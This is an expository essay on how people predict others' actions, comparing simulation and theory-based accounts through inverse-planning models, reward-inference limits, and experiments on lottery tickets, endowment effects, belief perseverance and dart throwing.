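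Csibra and Gergely argue that only teleological reasoning can reveal a goal that is new to the observer. In their example, a friend pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back, and repeats this several times. An observer who asks what desire would make *him* do this may find no answer. But if he notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink, he can recognise the washing as a quick way to cool it without diluting it. A simulation theorist could reply that the washing will seem sensible to the observer once he imagines wanting cool coffee. But he would then be judging the efficiency of a method he has already seen, which his own decision-making might never have produced.

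Csibra and Gergely conclude that association, simulation and teleological reasoning complement one another. For example, an association can immediately suggest a likely goal, which simulation or teleological reasoning can then check.

### Inverse planning

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) expresses the rationality principle in equations. In each situation, the target can take certain actions, each of which carries a penalty and leads to a new situation. The best plan reaches the goal with the lowest expected total penalty. In the paper's mazes, the penalty is 1 for a step north, south, east or west, √2 for a diagonal step, and 1 for standing still until the target reaches its goal.

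Real agents do not always take the cheapest option, so the model gives each action a probability:

P(action | goal) = exp(−b × cost) ÷ [the sum of exp(−b × cost) over all available actions].

Here, an action's "cost" means the total cost of the best plan that begins with it. *b* measures how reliably the target chooses low-cost actions. If *b* is 0, every action is equally likely, and if *b* is very large, the target almost always takes the one with the lowest cost.

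The observer then works backwards with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each goal in the light of what he has seen:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

The last term, the prior, is the probability the predictor gave to the goal beforehand. To predict what the target will do next, he works out the probability of each action under each goal, then averages across goals, weighting each goal by its probability.

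Suppose a woman leaves her house for shop A or shop B, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. The table lists invented step counts for each turn she can take, before and after someone closes a gate on the left-hand street.

| Her turn | To A, gate open | To B, gate open | To A, gate closed | To B, gate closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Right | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

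Let *b* be 0.5. On the first day the gate is open. If she wants to go to A, the probability that she turns left is exp(−2) ÷ [exp(−2) + exp(−4)], or about 0.88. If she wants to go to B, that probability is exp(−4) ÷ [exp(−4) + exp(−2.5)], or about 0.18. The observer sees her turn left. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and the probability that she is going to A is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.18), or about 0.83.

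The next day the gate is closed, and the observer assumes she is going to the same shop as before. If that shop is A, she will turn right with probability exp(−4) ÷ [exp(−4) + exp(−5)], or about 0.73. If it is B, the probability is exp(−2.5) ÷ [exp(−2.5) + exp(−6)], or about 0.97. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two goals gives 0.83 × 0.73 + 0.17 × 0.97, or about 0.77. He therefore expects her to turn right, although he has only seen her turn left. A predictor who relied on association would expect her to turn left again. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already used the method in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict actions when the constraints of an environment change.

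The result depends on both *b* and the prior. If *b* were 0.1, meaning the woman paid little attention to distance, her left turn would raise the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.58. If *b* were 2, the probability would rise above 0.99. If *b* were 0.5 but the observer had initially thought she was nine times as likely to want B as A, her left turn would raise the probability of A only to about 0.35, and he would still think B more likely.

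To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed them animations of dots moving through simple mazes and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people watched part of an alien's path and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, 16 people saw a complete path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien travel to its goal up to four times, and after each trip they judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point.

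People's judgements changed as would be expected if they assumed the alien moved efficiently. In some mazes, a wall with a gap in it stood between the alien and goal B. When the alien went round the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for B than when it took the same path round a solid wall, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers compared four models. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal along the way, and in the third, it may visit a subgoal first. The fourth is a simple heuristic that takes the goal to be whatever the alien most recently moved towards. The table gives the average correlation between each model and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

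| Model | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged afterwards | Future path predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best planning model, because on most paths the latest step pointed to the same goal as the path as a whole. It failed on paths where the latest steps could have led to either of two goals but the earlier ones favoured one of them. People predicted actions only in the third experiment, and to match their predictions, a model had to allow for subgoals. If an alien went out of its way to pass through the same spot from several starting points, people expected it to pass through that spot again.

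These correlations measure how well the models matched human observers, not how well the observers would have predicted real people. The experimenters designed the aliens' paths and told participants that the aliens were intelligent. The experiments are good evidence that people interpret simple movements as roughly efficient plans, but weaker evidence that they would be right to interpret each other's behaviour this way.

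Baker and colleagues assumed that the aliens could see the whole maze. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same formula for choosing actions but calculates costs from the situation the target *believes* it is in, so the observer infers goals and beliefs together. The observer could then account for a commuter who does not know that a gate is locked. Researchers have also automated much of this process. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of the target, with the beliefs, goals and other states that seem relevant, and adjusts it as needed. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses ordinary planning software to find the costs of two optimal plans for each candidate goal, then estimates the target's goal from these costs.

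### What the method still needs to know about the target

To predict which way the woman would turn, the observer needed a way to find good routes, a score for how well each route suited her, and a value of *b* to allow for her mistakes. He did not need to make decisions the way she did. She may have pictured the streets or asked a friend for directions, while he used a pencil and a table of scores.

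The prediction has to use the target's own energy needs and physical limits, but the predictor can learn these without sharing them. A robot's manual may list how much charge the robot uses on a steep street and how high a kerb its wheels can climb. The neighbour can use these figures in his calculation although he has no wheels or battery.

Csibra and Gergely conceded that goal-based inference and simulation are hard to tell apart when the target is another person, because the predictor can use his own planning system to find the efficient action. Butterfill goes further for infants, defending the view that nine-month-olds identify a goal by running their own motor processes in reverse, and that the rationality principle describes what they work out by doing so.

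Baker and colleagues accept that inverse planning could be either theory or simulation, and they suggest a way to tell which. Researchers could measure how each observer plans her own routes through a maze, then test whether inverting a model of that planning predicts how she interprets other people's movements. If people who keep close to walls also expected others to do so, this would favour simulation.

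The two methods give different predictions when the predictor finds some actions harder or easier than the target does and doesn't realise it. Suppose the left-hand street climbs a hill, and the observer has a bad knee that makes the climb feel like five extra steps. Before the woman leaves home on the first day, the correct probability that she will turn left is 0.53, averaged over the two shops. If he judges the climb by his own effort, he gets 0.20. When she does turn left, he puts the probability that she wants A at 0.95 instead of 0.83, because he would climb the hill only for A. A predictor who works from a street map makes neither mistake. But if the woman has the bad knee, the predictor with the map will be wrong, while an observer with the same bad knee will predict her correctly without knowing about hers.

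### Targets that plan badly

The number *b* represents a target's mistakes as random noise. This is often wrong, because people make some mistakes much more than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is easy to find, the agent goes there. In another maze, the route is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. Since the distance to each star is the same in both mazes, the formula gives the same probabilities for both and cannot explain the change. An observer who relied on the formula might conclude that the agent's preference had changed, when the agent had just not searched far enough.

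Mistakes about how a target plans lead to mistakes about what it wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 theoretical result that an incorrect model of someone's behaviour almost always leads to incorrect conclusions about their rewards, meaning how much they value different outcomes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that the inferred rewards can include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. For example, if commuters avoid a street because they wrongly believe it is closed, a model that ignores beliefs will infer that they dislike the street.

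The same review notes that researchers cannot separate the scale of a person's rewards from the amount of noise in her choices. The formula contains only the product of *b* and cost, so doubling *b* and halving every cost leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Someone who often takes the long way round may be careless, or she may hardly mind walking. Even when the observer knows exactly how the target plans, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that an observer cannot tell apart with any amount of data from that one pattern of behaviour. For example, if a walker gains some pleasure on entering a street and loses the same amount on leaving it, her choice of route will not change, so an observer cannot tell whether she feels this pleasure.

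Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and limitations. An observer who sees only her behaviour has to infer both parts, but *any* reward function is compatible with *any* behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who walks to shop A every day may want to go there and plan well, may want to avoid it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her goal, or may want nothing and simply walk there.

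Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with problems of this kind. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any combination of planner and reward function must generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. But some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the description. In one, the person values nothing and her planner just produces the behaviour. In another, she values whatever action she takes. They argue that a realistic account of her preferences and biases would be longer, because it has to contain more information. It also has an opposite of about the same length, in which both her preferences and her planning are reversed. Parts of the argument are only semi-formal, since the length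 of a program depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a reasonable one.

This result limits what an observer can learn about a person's goals, but it does not show that he cannot predict her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he can already predict everything she will do. The competing explanations differ only about why she does it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a similar gap in an earlier method, which could learn enough to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward function.

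Real observers have seen only some of a person's behaviour, and the explanation they choose for it affects what they predict. Suppose a woman has turned left every morning for a month. If she does so to reach shop A, she will probably turn right when a gate blocks the left-hand route. If she does so out of habit, she may still turn left and walk up to the closed gate. Her past turns fit both explanations, so the observer's prediction depends on what he assumes about how she makes decisions.

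Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's planning or rewards that he cannot get from watching them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. A simulation theorist might say that people share these assumptions because their minds are alike, but people could also have learned them from each other. *Supervised Reward Inference* gets the missing information from examples of behaviour for which the rewards are known. Its method doesn't assume a particular kind of planner, so it can learn from people who plan badly in many different ways.

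### Modelling a limited planner

Some researchers replace random noise with a description of how planning goes wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the target as a planner that looks ahead only so far. In each search, the planner can examine a limited number of situations, and this limit varies randomly from one search to the next. When it reaches the limit, it follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and it plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

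In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not realising that it should have collected two more keys first, and gets stuck. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem, since the agent has just made it unreachable. Their program, which models the agent as a limited planner, correctly identifies the blue gem as the goal. The program also often needs far less computation than an older method, because it extends each possible plan only as the agent moves instead of working out every plan in advance.

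Jacob and colleagues infer both a target's goals and how long it plans. They tested this on simulated agents that looked between one and twenty steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model predicted the agents' next moves with 44% accuracy, compared with 20% for a model that treated mistakes as noise. This comparison favoured their method, because they generated the agents' behaviour with the same kind of search that the model assumes. On records of people describing colours to each other and playing chess, the method did at least as well as the noise model. The planning times it inferred were also related to the players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests they measured something real.

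*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies similar ideas to robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and their order. It also assumes that the demonstrator plans imperfectly, both in choosing the steps of the task and in carrying out each movement.

These models make the predictor's calculation resemble the target's decision process. To predict an agent that looks two steps ahead, the method of Jacob and colleagues runs a search that stops after two steps. The more a target's mistakes depend on how it plans, the more closely the predictor has to follow the same procedure. But the predictor doesn't have to be a short-sighted planner itself, since a computer can run a two-step search for one target and a twenty-step search for another. A person who simulates can run only his own decision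 process, so he has to correct for how it differs from the target's.

### Predicting habits with short programs

People often act without planning. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) points to extensive evidence that people act from habit, which depends on past rewards, and argues that it would be a mistake to interpret all behaviour as rational planning. An observer does not need to know where a pedestrian is going to predict that she will wait for the green light and then cross.

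In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore predict actions without inferring goals. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model part of a target's behaviour and has the model write many short programs that could have produced that behaviour. Each program specifies one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a high probability and divides the small remainder among the other actions, to allow for errors. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which programs best fit the observed behaviour, and combines the predictions of the most probable ones.

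In one test, ten people moved around a grid with coloured blocks, acting out routines such as patrolling. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players' next actions about as accurately as these observers, and more accurately than *AutoToM*, which uses inverse planning, or a neural network trained to imitate behaviour. However, the researchers had told the players which routines to follow, and this suited ROTE, which looks for routines. Human observers were still much better at predicting some tasks, including goal-directed ones such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The tests used small language models from 2024, and Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger models might close the gap.

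They also tested ROTE in a simulated house, on agents that used language models to do chores, and it again predicted better than the other methods. Its accuracy fell when the researchers restricted it to programs with a rigid set of states, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. In all these tests, they told the language model to assume that the target was following a simple fixed routine, even when it was carrying out a complex plan. ROTE could therefore predict a planner fairly well from a program that misdescribed how the planner made decisions.

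## Experiments on where people mispredict each other

A predictor's mistakes are better evidence of how it works than its successes, because simulation and theory-based prediction should fail in different cases. In 1992 Stich and Nichols based a test on this difference.

Suppose human decision-making has a quirk that hardly anyone has noticed. For example, shoppers choosing among identical nightdresses laid out in a row tend to prefer the ones at the right-hand end. A predictor who relies on stored information about people will miss this, because he has no information about the quirk. A predictor who simulates has the quirk himself, so if he gives his own decision machinery the right pretend inputs, it should favour the right-hand end too. As Stich and Nichols point out, his ignorance of psychology won't stop him from predicting correctly.

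They call a prediction *cognitively penetrable* if the predictor's knowledge or ignorance of psychology affects it. Theory-based predictions are penetrable, but they argue that simulations should not be. So if people are regularly surprised by how others behave, this counts against simulation, provided that predictor and target have similar decision machinery and the predictor's pretend inputs are right. As the error bound showed, a failure of either condition could explain the error. Most people who hear about the nightdresses expect shoppers to choose at random. But hearing a description is a poor way to get the inputs right, and the later experiments were designed to improve on it.

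### Lottery tickets

In a study published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers choose their ticket and handed the others one. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who hadn't. Langer explained the gap as an "illusion of control", a feeling that choosing a ticket improves its chances.

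Stich and Nichols described the experiment to undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two groups. Two simulation theorists, Paul Harris and Alvin Goldman, objected that the students had probably used the wrong pretend inputs. The students had heard about both groups at once and had a minute or two to think about a ticket that Langer's buyers had held for days. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and designed a better test with two colleagues.

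In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues first repeated Langer's experiment without the delay. They offered 30 people a ticket in a $30 lottery for judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Half chose their ticket from three, and half were given one. About five minutes later, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The average price was $6.29 among those who had chosen and $1.60 among the rest.

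The researchers then filmed an actor going through the procedure twice. The two tapes were identical except for the first two minutes, in which he either chose a ticket or received one. Each observer watched one tape, then predicted the actor's answers about the grammar of the sentences and the price he would ask for his ticket. The 38 people who saw him choose predicted $7.82 on average, and the 39 who saw him receive a ticket predicted $9.37. Some predictions were absurdly high, and without those above $15 the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same observers predicted 84% of the grammar answers correctly, and Nichols and colleagues find it quite plausible that people use simulation for that task.

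These results are weaker than they look. In the trimmed data, observers did expect the chooser to ask for $1.15 more, while the real gap was $4.69. The reported tests compare the two tapes, which shows only that the predicted gap could be zero. Showing that observers had missed the effect required a test of whether the predicted gap was smaller than the real one, and this would have been difficult with such scattered guesses.

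The effect that the observers missed may also not be real. Anton Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments under similar conditions and could not reproduce the difference in prices. They suggested that it depends on an unknown combination of factors, so nobody can be sure that the observers took in the right ones. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that the effect did not have to be easy to produce, because their own sellers had shown it and the tape included everything those sellers had experienced. Kühberger's group also suggested that watching the actor might have led observers to read his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols and colleagues answered that people can usually see the person they are predicting, so if seeing the person suppresses simulation, a large part of everyday prediction must work in some other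 way.

The second answer is good, but the first is good only if the difference among the 30 sellers was real. With 15 people in each group and four failed replications elsewhere, the difference could have been due to chance, in which case the observers who predicted no difference were right.

Later evidence has also undermined Langer's explanation. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number from 1 to 6, and they bet 21 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number. Across the experiments, people who chose were rarely more confident of winning than people who didn't. When they were, it was because some people already believed that certain tickets were lucky. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will take it if she can choose, but will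 seldom get it by chance, so choosers end up more confident even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's mind.

The first nine of these experiments measured confidence, bets and satisfaction, not resale prices. People might still ask more for a ticket they chose, either because they like it or because they would hate to sell it and then see it win. But until someone establishes when the price gap appears, people's failure to predict it is weak evidence against simulation.

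### Coffee mugs

The *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it, is much easier to produce. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a mug and ask how much money they would take for it. They let others choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups can leave with either a mug or money, but those who already have the mug want more money in place of it.

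In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people can foresee this change in themselves. An experimenter showed university classes a mug with the school's logo. About half the students filled in a form that asked them to imagine owning the mug and to say whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts from 25 cents to $10. Then every student received a mug and filled in a similar form, this time for real money. The table shows the average lowest price at which they would sell.

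| Group | People | Price they predicted | Price they asked as owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, predicted first | 14 | $3.73 | $5.40 |
| Carnegie Mellon, no prediction | 13 | – | $6.46 |
| Pittsburgh, predicted first | 22 | $3.27 | $4.56 |
| Pittsburgh, no prediction | 17 | – | $4.98 |

When students predicted their own selling price a few minutes before setting it, they underestimated it by more than a dollar. Students who had made a prediction asked for slightly less than those who had not, perhaps because they stayed close to the figure they had written down, but the difference was not significant.

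Nothing in this experiment rewarded an accurate prediction, so Loewenstein and Adler ran another with 106 executives on courses at Northwestern University. They told half of them that a coin toss would decide whether they got a mug, and had them set a binding selling price before the toss. The average was $4.16. In the other half, people who had already won a mug asked for $5.96, and people who had lost the toss valued it at $4.05. The researchers measured the error as a share of the gap between owners and non-owners:

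(5.96 − 4.16) ÷ (5.96 − 4.05) = 0.94.

A score of 0 would mean that people predicted their price perfectly, and a score of 1 would mean that imagining ownership made no difference. Of the 34 people who had set a price in advance and then won their mug, 17 wished they had asked for more and three wished they had asked for less.

Nichols and colleagues argued that simulation theorists would also struggle to explain the students' mistake. A difference in decision machinery cannot be the cause, because the students were predicting their own behavior. The pretend input was only that they owned a mug they had just examined. If people can't manage that, it is hard to explain how they predict anything more complicated. On the theory view, the students were wrong because ordinary beliefs about psychology do not include the endowment effect.

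However, the input may be less simple than it sounds. Loewenstein and Adler point out that a person has to imagine owning the mug and being used to it, and then how parting with it would feel. In an unpublished experiment they mention, new owners ranked an object no higher among other objects than before, and showed their attachment only when asked to exchange it. A student who imagined the pleasure of having a mug, but not the loss of it, would have run his simulation on the wrong input. This could also explain why people learn so little about the effect from a lifetime of owning things, since they rarely have to give up something they have just acquired.

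### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The psychologist Lee Ross and his co-workers gave people false evidence that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them the evidence was false. Many still believed they were good at it, an effect psychologists call *belief perseverance*.

Stich and Nichols count belief perseverance as another effect that people fail to predict. The evidence is informal but persuasive. For years, social psychologists gave participants false information about themselves and explained the deception afterwards, assuming that the explanation would undo the harm. But participants who had been told they had a talent kept believing it, and so did people who only watched them being deceived and then corrected. The observers' minds thus worked in the same way as the participants', yet the effect came as a surprise.

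### Whether beliefs can spoil a simulation

Heal agreed that ignorance alone cannot spoil a simulation. If a predictor's machinery works like the target's and has the right inputs, it doesn't matter that he has never heard of the endowment effect. But she argued that false beliefs can spoil a simulation, because the predictor's beliefs about the target and about people in general can interfere at any stage.

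A predictor's beliefs can interfere with his simulation before it starts. Suppose he wrongly believes that every devout Catholic expects to go to hell for working in a hospital that performs abortions. To predict whether a Catholic doctor will accept a job in one, he may give his decision machinery a pretend belief that the doctor does not have. His beliefs can also interfere at the end. His simulation might correctly show that the doctor will refuse, but he has heard that a close friend of hers expects her to accept, and he sets the result aside without noticing. Beliefs can also interfere while the simulation is running. If he is furious because he thinks someone has erased his computer files, his decision machinery may work differently on pretend inputs, just as it would on real ones. The friend's opinion may also lead him to stop searching his memory before he reaches the consideration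 that would have decided the matter for the doctor.

Stich and Nichols conceded all of this, and withdrew their claim that simulations cannot be cognitively penetrable. But they pointed out that nobody had identified a belief that could account for the lottery or mug results, and Heal herself thought contamination was unlikely to explain them. One candidate is the belief that a ticket's chances are the same whoever picks it. An observer who held this belief might simulate a higher price for the chosen ticket but dismiss that price as silly. Experimenters could test this by asking some observers for a price before they had time to reflect.

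### Whether only rational steps can be simulated

Heal preferred the explanation that simulation has a limited range. Pretend beliefs and desires cannot have all the effects of real ones, or people would act on them. She proposed that pretend states lead to further thoughts only where the step is rational, or at least intelligible. Owning a mug does not make it better, so an owner's stronger desire to keep it is not intelligible, and a simulation will not reproduce it. She gave the same explanation for the findings on lottery tickets, nightdresses and belief perseverance.

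Heal counted the ordinary short cuts people take when deciding quickly and under pressure as rational enough, even if they fall short of the standards of logic or probability theory. Stich and Nichols objected that she gave no way to tell in advance how much irrationality is too much. They used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who is more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees.

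People who predict that Mr Tees will be more upset than the other traveller are probably right, though Stich and Nichols knew of no attempt to check. Both men have missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it, so it is hard to see why Mr Tees has more reason to be upset. His reaction seems no more rational than asking more for a mug because one owns it. The obvious difference is that people predict his reaction but fail to predict the mug owner's.

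Stich and Nichols made the same point with a well-known reasoning error. Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that people are good at predicting this error. Heal would therefore have to say that the error is less irrational than belief perseverance, and they saw no reason to think so except that her account required it. Her account was then using "rational" to mean "what people predict correctly", so no wrong prediction could count against her claim that people can simulate rational thinking.

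Heal could make the restriction testable by classifying reactions as intelligible or not before looking at the prediction errors. People who knew nothing about the experiments could rate how much sense each reaction makes, and researchers could then check whether the ratings matched the errors. However, the raters might judge a reaction intelligible just because they would have expected it.

Stich and Nichols preferred to keep Heal's restriction but drop the word "rational". On their amended view, pretend beliefs and desires drive only some of the many mental mechanisms that real ones drive. Researchers can't work out which ones from first principles, so they have to find out case by case. For example, imagining a near miss may trigger the mechanism that makes Mr Tees miserable, but imagining owning a mug may not trigger the one that attaches people to their mugs.

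This makes simulation much harder to refute, because when people mispredict an effect, a simulation theorist can say that pretend inputs do not reach the mechanism behind it. Stich and Nichols admitted that the theory view has the same freedom, since its supporters can always say that people's theory is incomplete. Supporters of either view can explain any error afterwards, but neither view predicts which errors people will make. The ignorance test therefore works only against the original, unrestricted version of simulation, which holds that people can make off-line any decision they make for real.

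### Errors that lean towards the predictor

The direction of people's errors can still be evidence of how they make predictions. If they use themselves as a model, their predictions should lean towards what they themselves currently think and want, whereas mistakes that come from not knowing a fact about psychology need not depend on their own situation.

Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found that mug owners and buyers each expected the other group's price to be closer to their own than it was. They gave 31 students a mug each and asked for their lowest selling price, and asked 30 others for the most they would pay for one. Owners wanted $5.40 on average and buyers offered $1.56. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.06.

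Not knowing a fact about ownership would explain why both groups underestimated the gap, but not by itself why owners and buyers were wrong in opposite directions. Within each group, students who valued the mug more also guessed higher prices for the other side. This is weaker evidence of egocentric error because the experimenters had not told anyone that the campus shop sold the mug for $5.95. A student who thought the mug was expensive could sensibly ask more for it and expect others to do the same.

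Both groups missed only about 35% of the gap by Loewenstein and Adler's measure, compared with 94% among the executives. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since these buyers had to spend their own money and the executives did not. But the students clearly expected owners and buyers to differ. They may have combined their own reactions with the common knowledge that sellers ask for more than buyers offer.

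If people predict others' behavior from stored information, as the theory view holds, learning about the endowment effect should make their predictions more accurate. Some of the students in Van Boven and colleagues' study had covered the effect in lectures and readings, including a mug experiment very like this one. Their average error was $1.54, compared with $1.17 for the other students, a difference that was not significant. The theory view does not easily explain this result, but the researchers did not check how much the students had learned. In a second experiment, a $2 reward for accuracy made no significant difference either, so carelessness probably does not explain the errors.

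In their last experiment, Van Boven and colleagues asked 54 students to buy a mug for someone else. Each had $10 to spend and could keep the change, but got nothing if the owner rejected the offer. The researchers had first given 29 of the students a mug of their own. These students offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 for the others. The students with mugs also said they would want more if they were selling ($5.91 compared with $5.06) and estimated that the actual owner would ask for more ($5.35 compared with $4.90), but the second difference was not significant.

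Chance decided who got a mug, so the two groups presumably knew equally much about psychology. The owners learned something from having a mug that they had not learned from imagining one. The amended view would predict this if attachment responds to real ownership and not to pretend ownership. Giving people a mug also puts them in the target's actual situation, which is the simpler method that Stich and Nichols never disputed. That method is still imperfect. Owners in the earlier experiments had asked for about $7, more than the new owners thought they would want themselves, and owners tend to underestimate what other owners ask.

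People make a similar mistake about information. They find it hard to set aside what they know when predicting someone who doesn't know it, which is called the *curse of knowledge*. The neighbour has this problem if his knowledge that the gate is locked affects his pretend inputs. A closely related error is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was.

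People's own knowledge can interfere with their judgements of what others believe. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, describes a task given to WBA, a patient with brain damage. In the task, a neighbour watches someone put a passport in a pizza box and then leaves. The person swaps the passport for a pair of scissors, and the neighbour returns to see the closed box. WBA, who knew about the swap, nearly always said the neighbour would think the box contained scissors. But he could easily attribute a false belief in tasks where he did not know the truth himself. He also did badly on tests of self-restraint unrelated to understanding other minds. Saxe concludes that people often have to suppress their own beliefs to judge someone else's, but she does not think this shows that they reach the judgement by simulation.

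Her caution is reasonable, because people who predict with a theory can also make egocentric errors. Suppose Nichols wants to predict who Stich would think was president if Bill Clinton had died in office. According to a theory of inference, the answer depends on Stich's other beliefs, such as who he thinks the vice-president is. They have never discussed this, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Stich and Nichols say that this is almost the only serious proposal for how a theory-based predictor could fill such gaps. If Stich doesn't share the belief, Nichols will err in the same direction as a simulator who fails to keep his own beliefs out of his inputs. Both predictors rely on the target sharing the beliefs they have filled in.

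Some errors are not biased towards what the predictor knows or thinks, and these are harder for simulation theorists to explain. Saxe describes another patient, PF, who knew that the box contained scissors but mostly answered that the neighbour would expect pizza. Young children also make errors of this kind. In experiments that Heinz Wimmer and colleagues reported in 1988, two children sat facing each other with a closed box between them, and one of them looked inside. Three-year-olds who had looked said that they knew what was in the box. When the other child had looked, many of them agreed that she had, but said that she did *not* know what was in it. A child who imagined looking into the box herself should have said that the other child knew. The mistake makes more sense if the three-year-olds had not yet learned that people find things out by seeing them.

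Stich and Nichols concluded that distinguishing an incomplete theory from a restricted simulation would require a different kind of evidence, and they suggested studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If people predict others with the same machinery they use to decide for themselves, damage to it should impair their predictions in matching ways. If they use a separate store of information, someone could make bizarre decisions and still be excellent at predicting others.

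## Adults who share, or lack, what they are predicting

If people predict others by simulation, their accuracy should depend on how closely they resemble the target. Researchers can test this by comparing people who differ in what they share with a target. Someone watching a film of himself shares nearly everything with the target. Someone born without arms has never controlled an arm, so he has little to draw on when simulating a person throwing a ball.

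Most of these studies are about predicting movements rather than choices. On one theory, a spectator predicts where a dart will land by *motor simulation*, in which her brain covertly runs the commands that would make her own arm move like the thrower's. If so, the systems that control her movements must resemble the thrower's. Those systems carry out decisions that other systems have already made, so a finding about darts may not hold for predicting whether someone will choose a wet field or a dry road.

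### Watching one's own throws

Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, filmed 104 non-experts from the side as they threw darts at a board divided into three horizontal bands. At least a week later, each participant watched clips of their own throws and clips of a partner's. Every clip stopped just before the dart left the hand, and the viewer had to say which band the dart had hit. Both partners watched the same two tapes in the same order, so each tape showed one of them their own throws and the other their partner's. Participants were not told which answers were right.

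The researchers scored the answers with a measure called d′, which is 0 for someone guessing and rises as they get better at telling two outcomes apart. In the first half of the trials, people scored 0.59 on their own throws and 0.57 on the other person's. In the second half, they scored 0.74 and 0.60. For a viewer who chooses between two neighbouring bands and favours neither, the later scores mean being right about 64% and 62% of the time.

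This advantage was small and statistically significant only in the second half. Knoblich and Flach had allowed for a late effect before the experiment, since people rarely see themselves from the side and may need time to connect what they see with what throwing feels like. Seeing the thrower's head made a bigger difference than being the thrower. Viewers who saw the head and body scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.60 for those who saw the body without the head and 0.48 for those who saw only the throwing arm. Anyone can use the direction of a thrower's gaze, even if they throw differently.

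Each pair watched identical tapes, so the advantage cannot have arisen because some people's throws are easier to read. It could still come from familiarity. If a man knows that he leans back before a high throw and uses this fact, his prediction is theory-based. The participants also knew whom they were watching. Knoblich and Flach mention a handwriting study in which people predicted the next stroke better for their own writing, even though nobody had told them whose it was. That rules out deliberate use of self-knowledge, but people have been looking at their own handwriting for years. Few people have watched themselves throw darts from the side, so the dart experiment is less open to the objection about familiarity.

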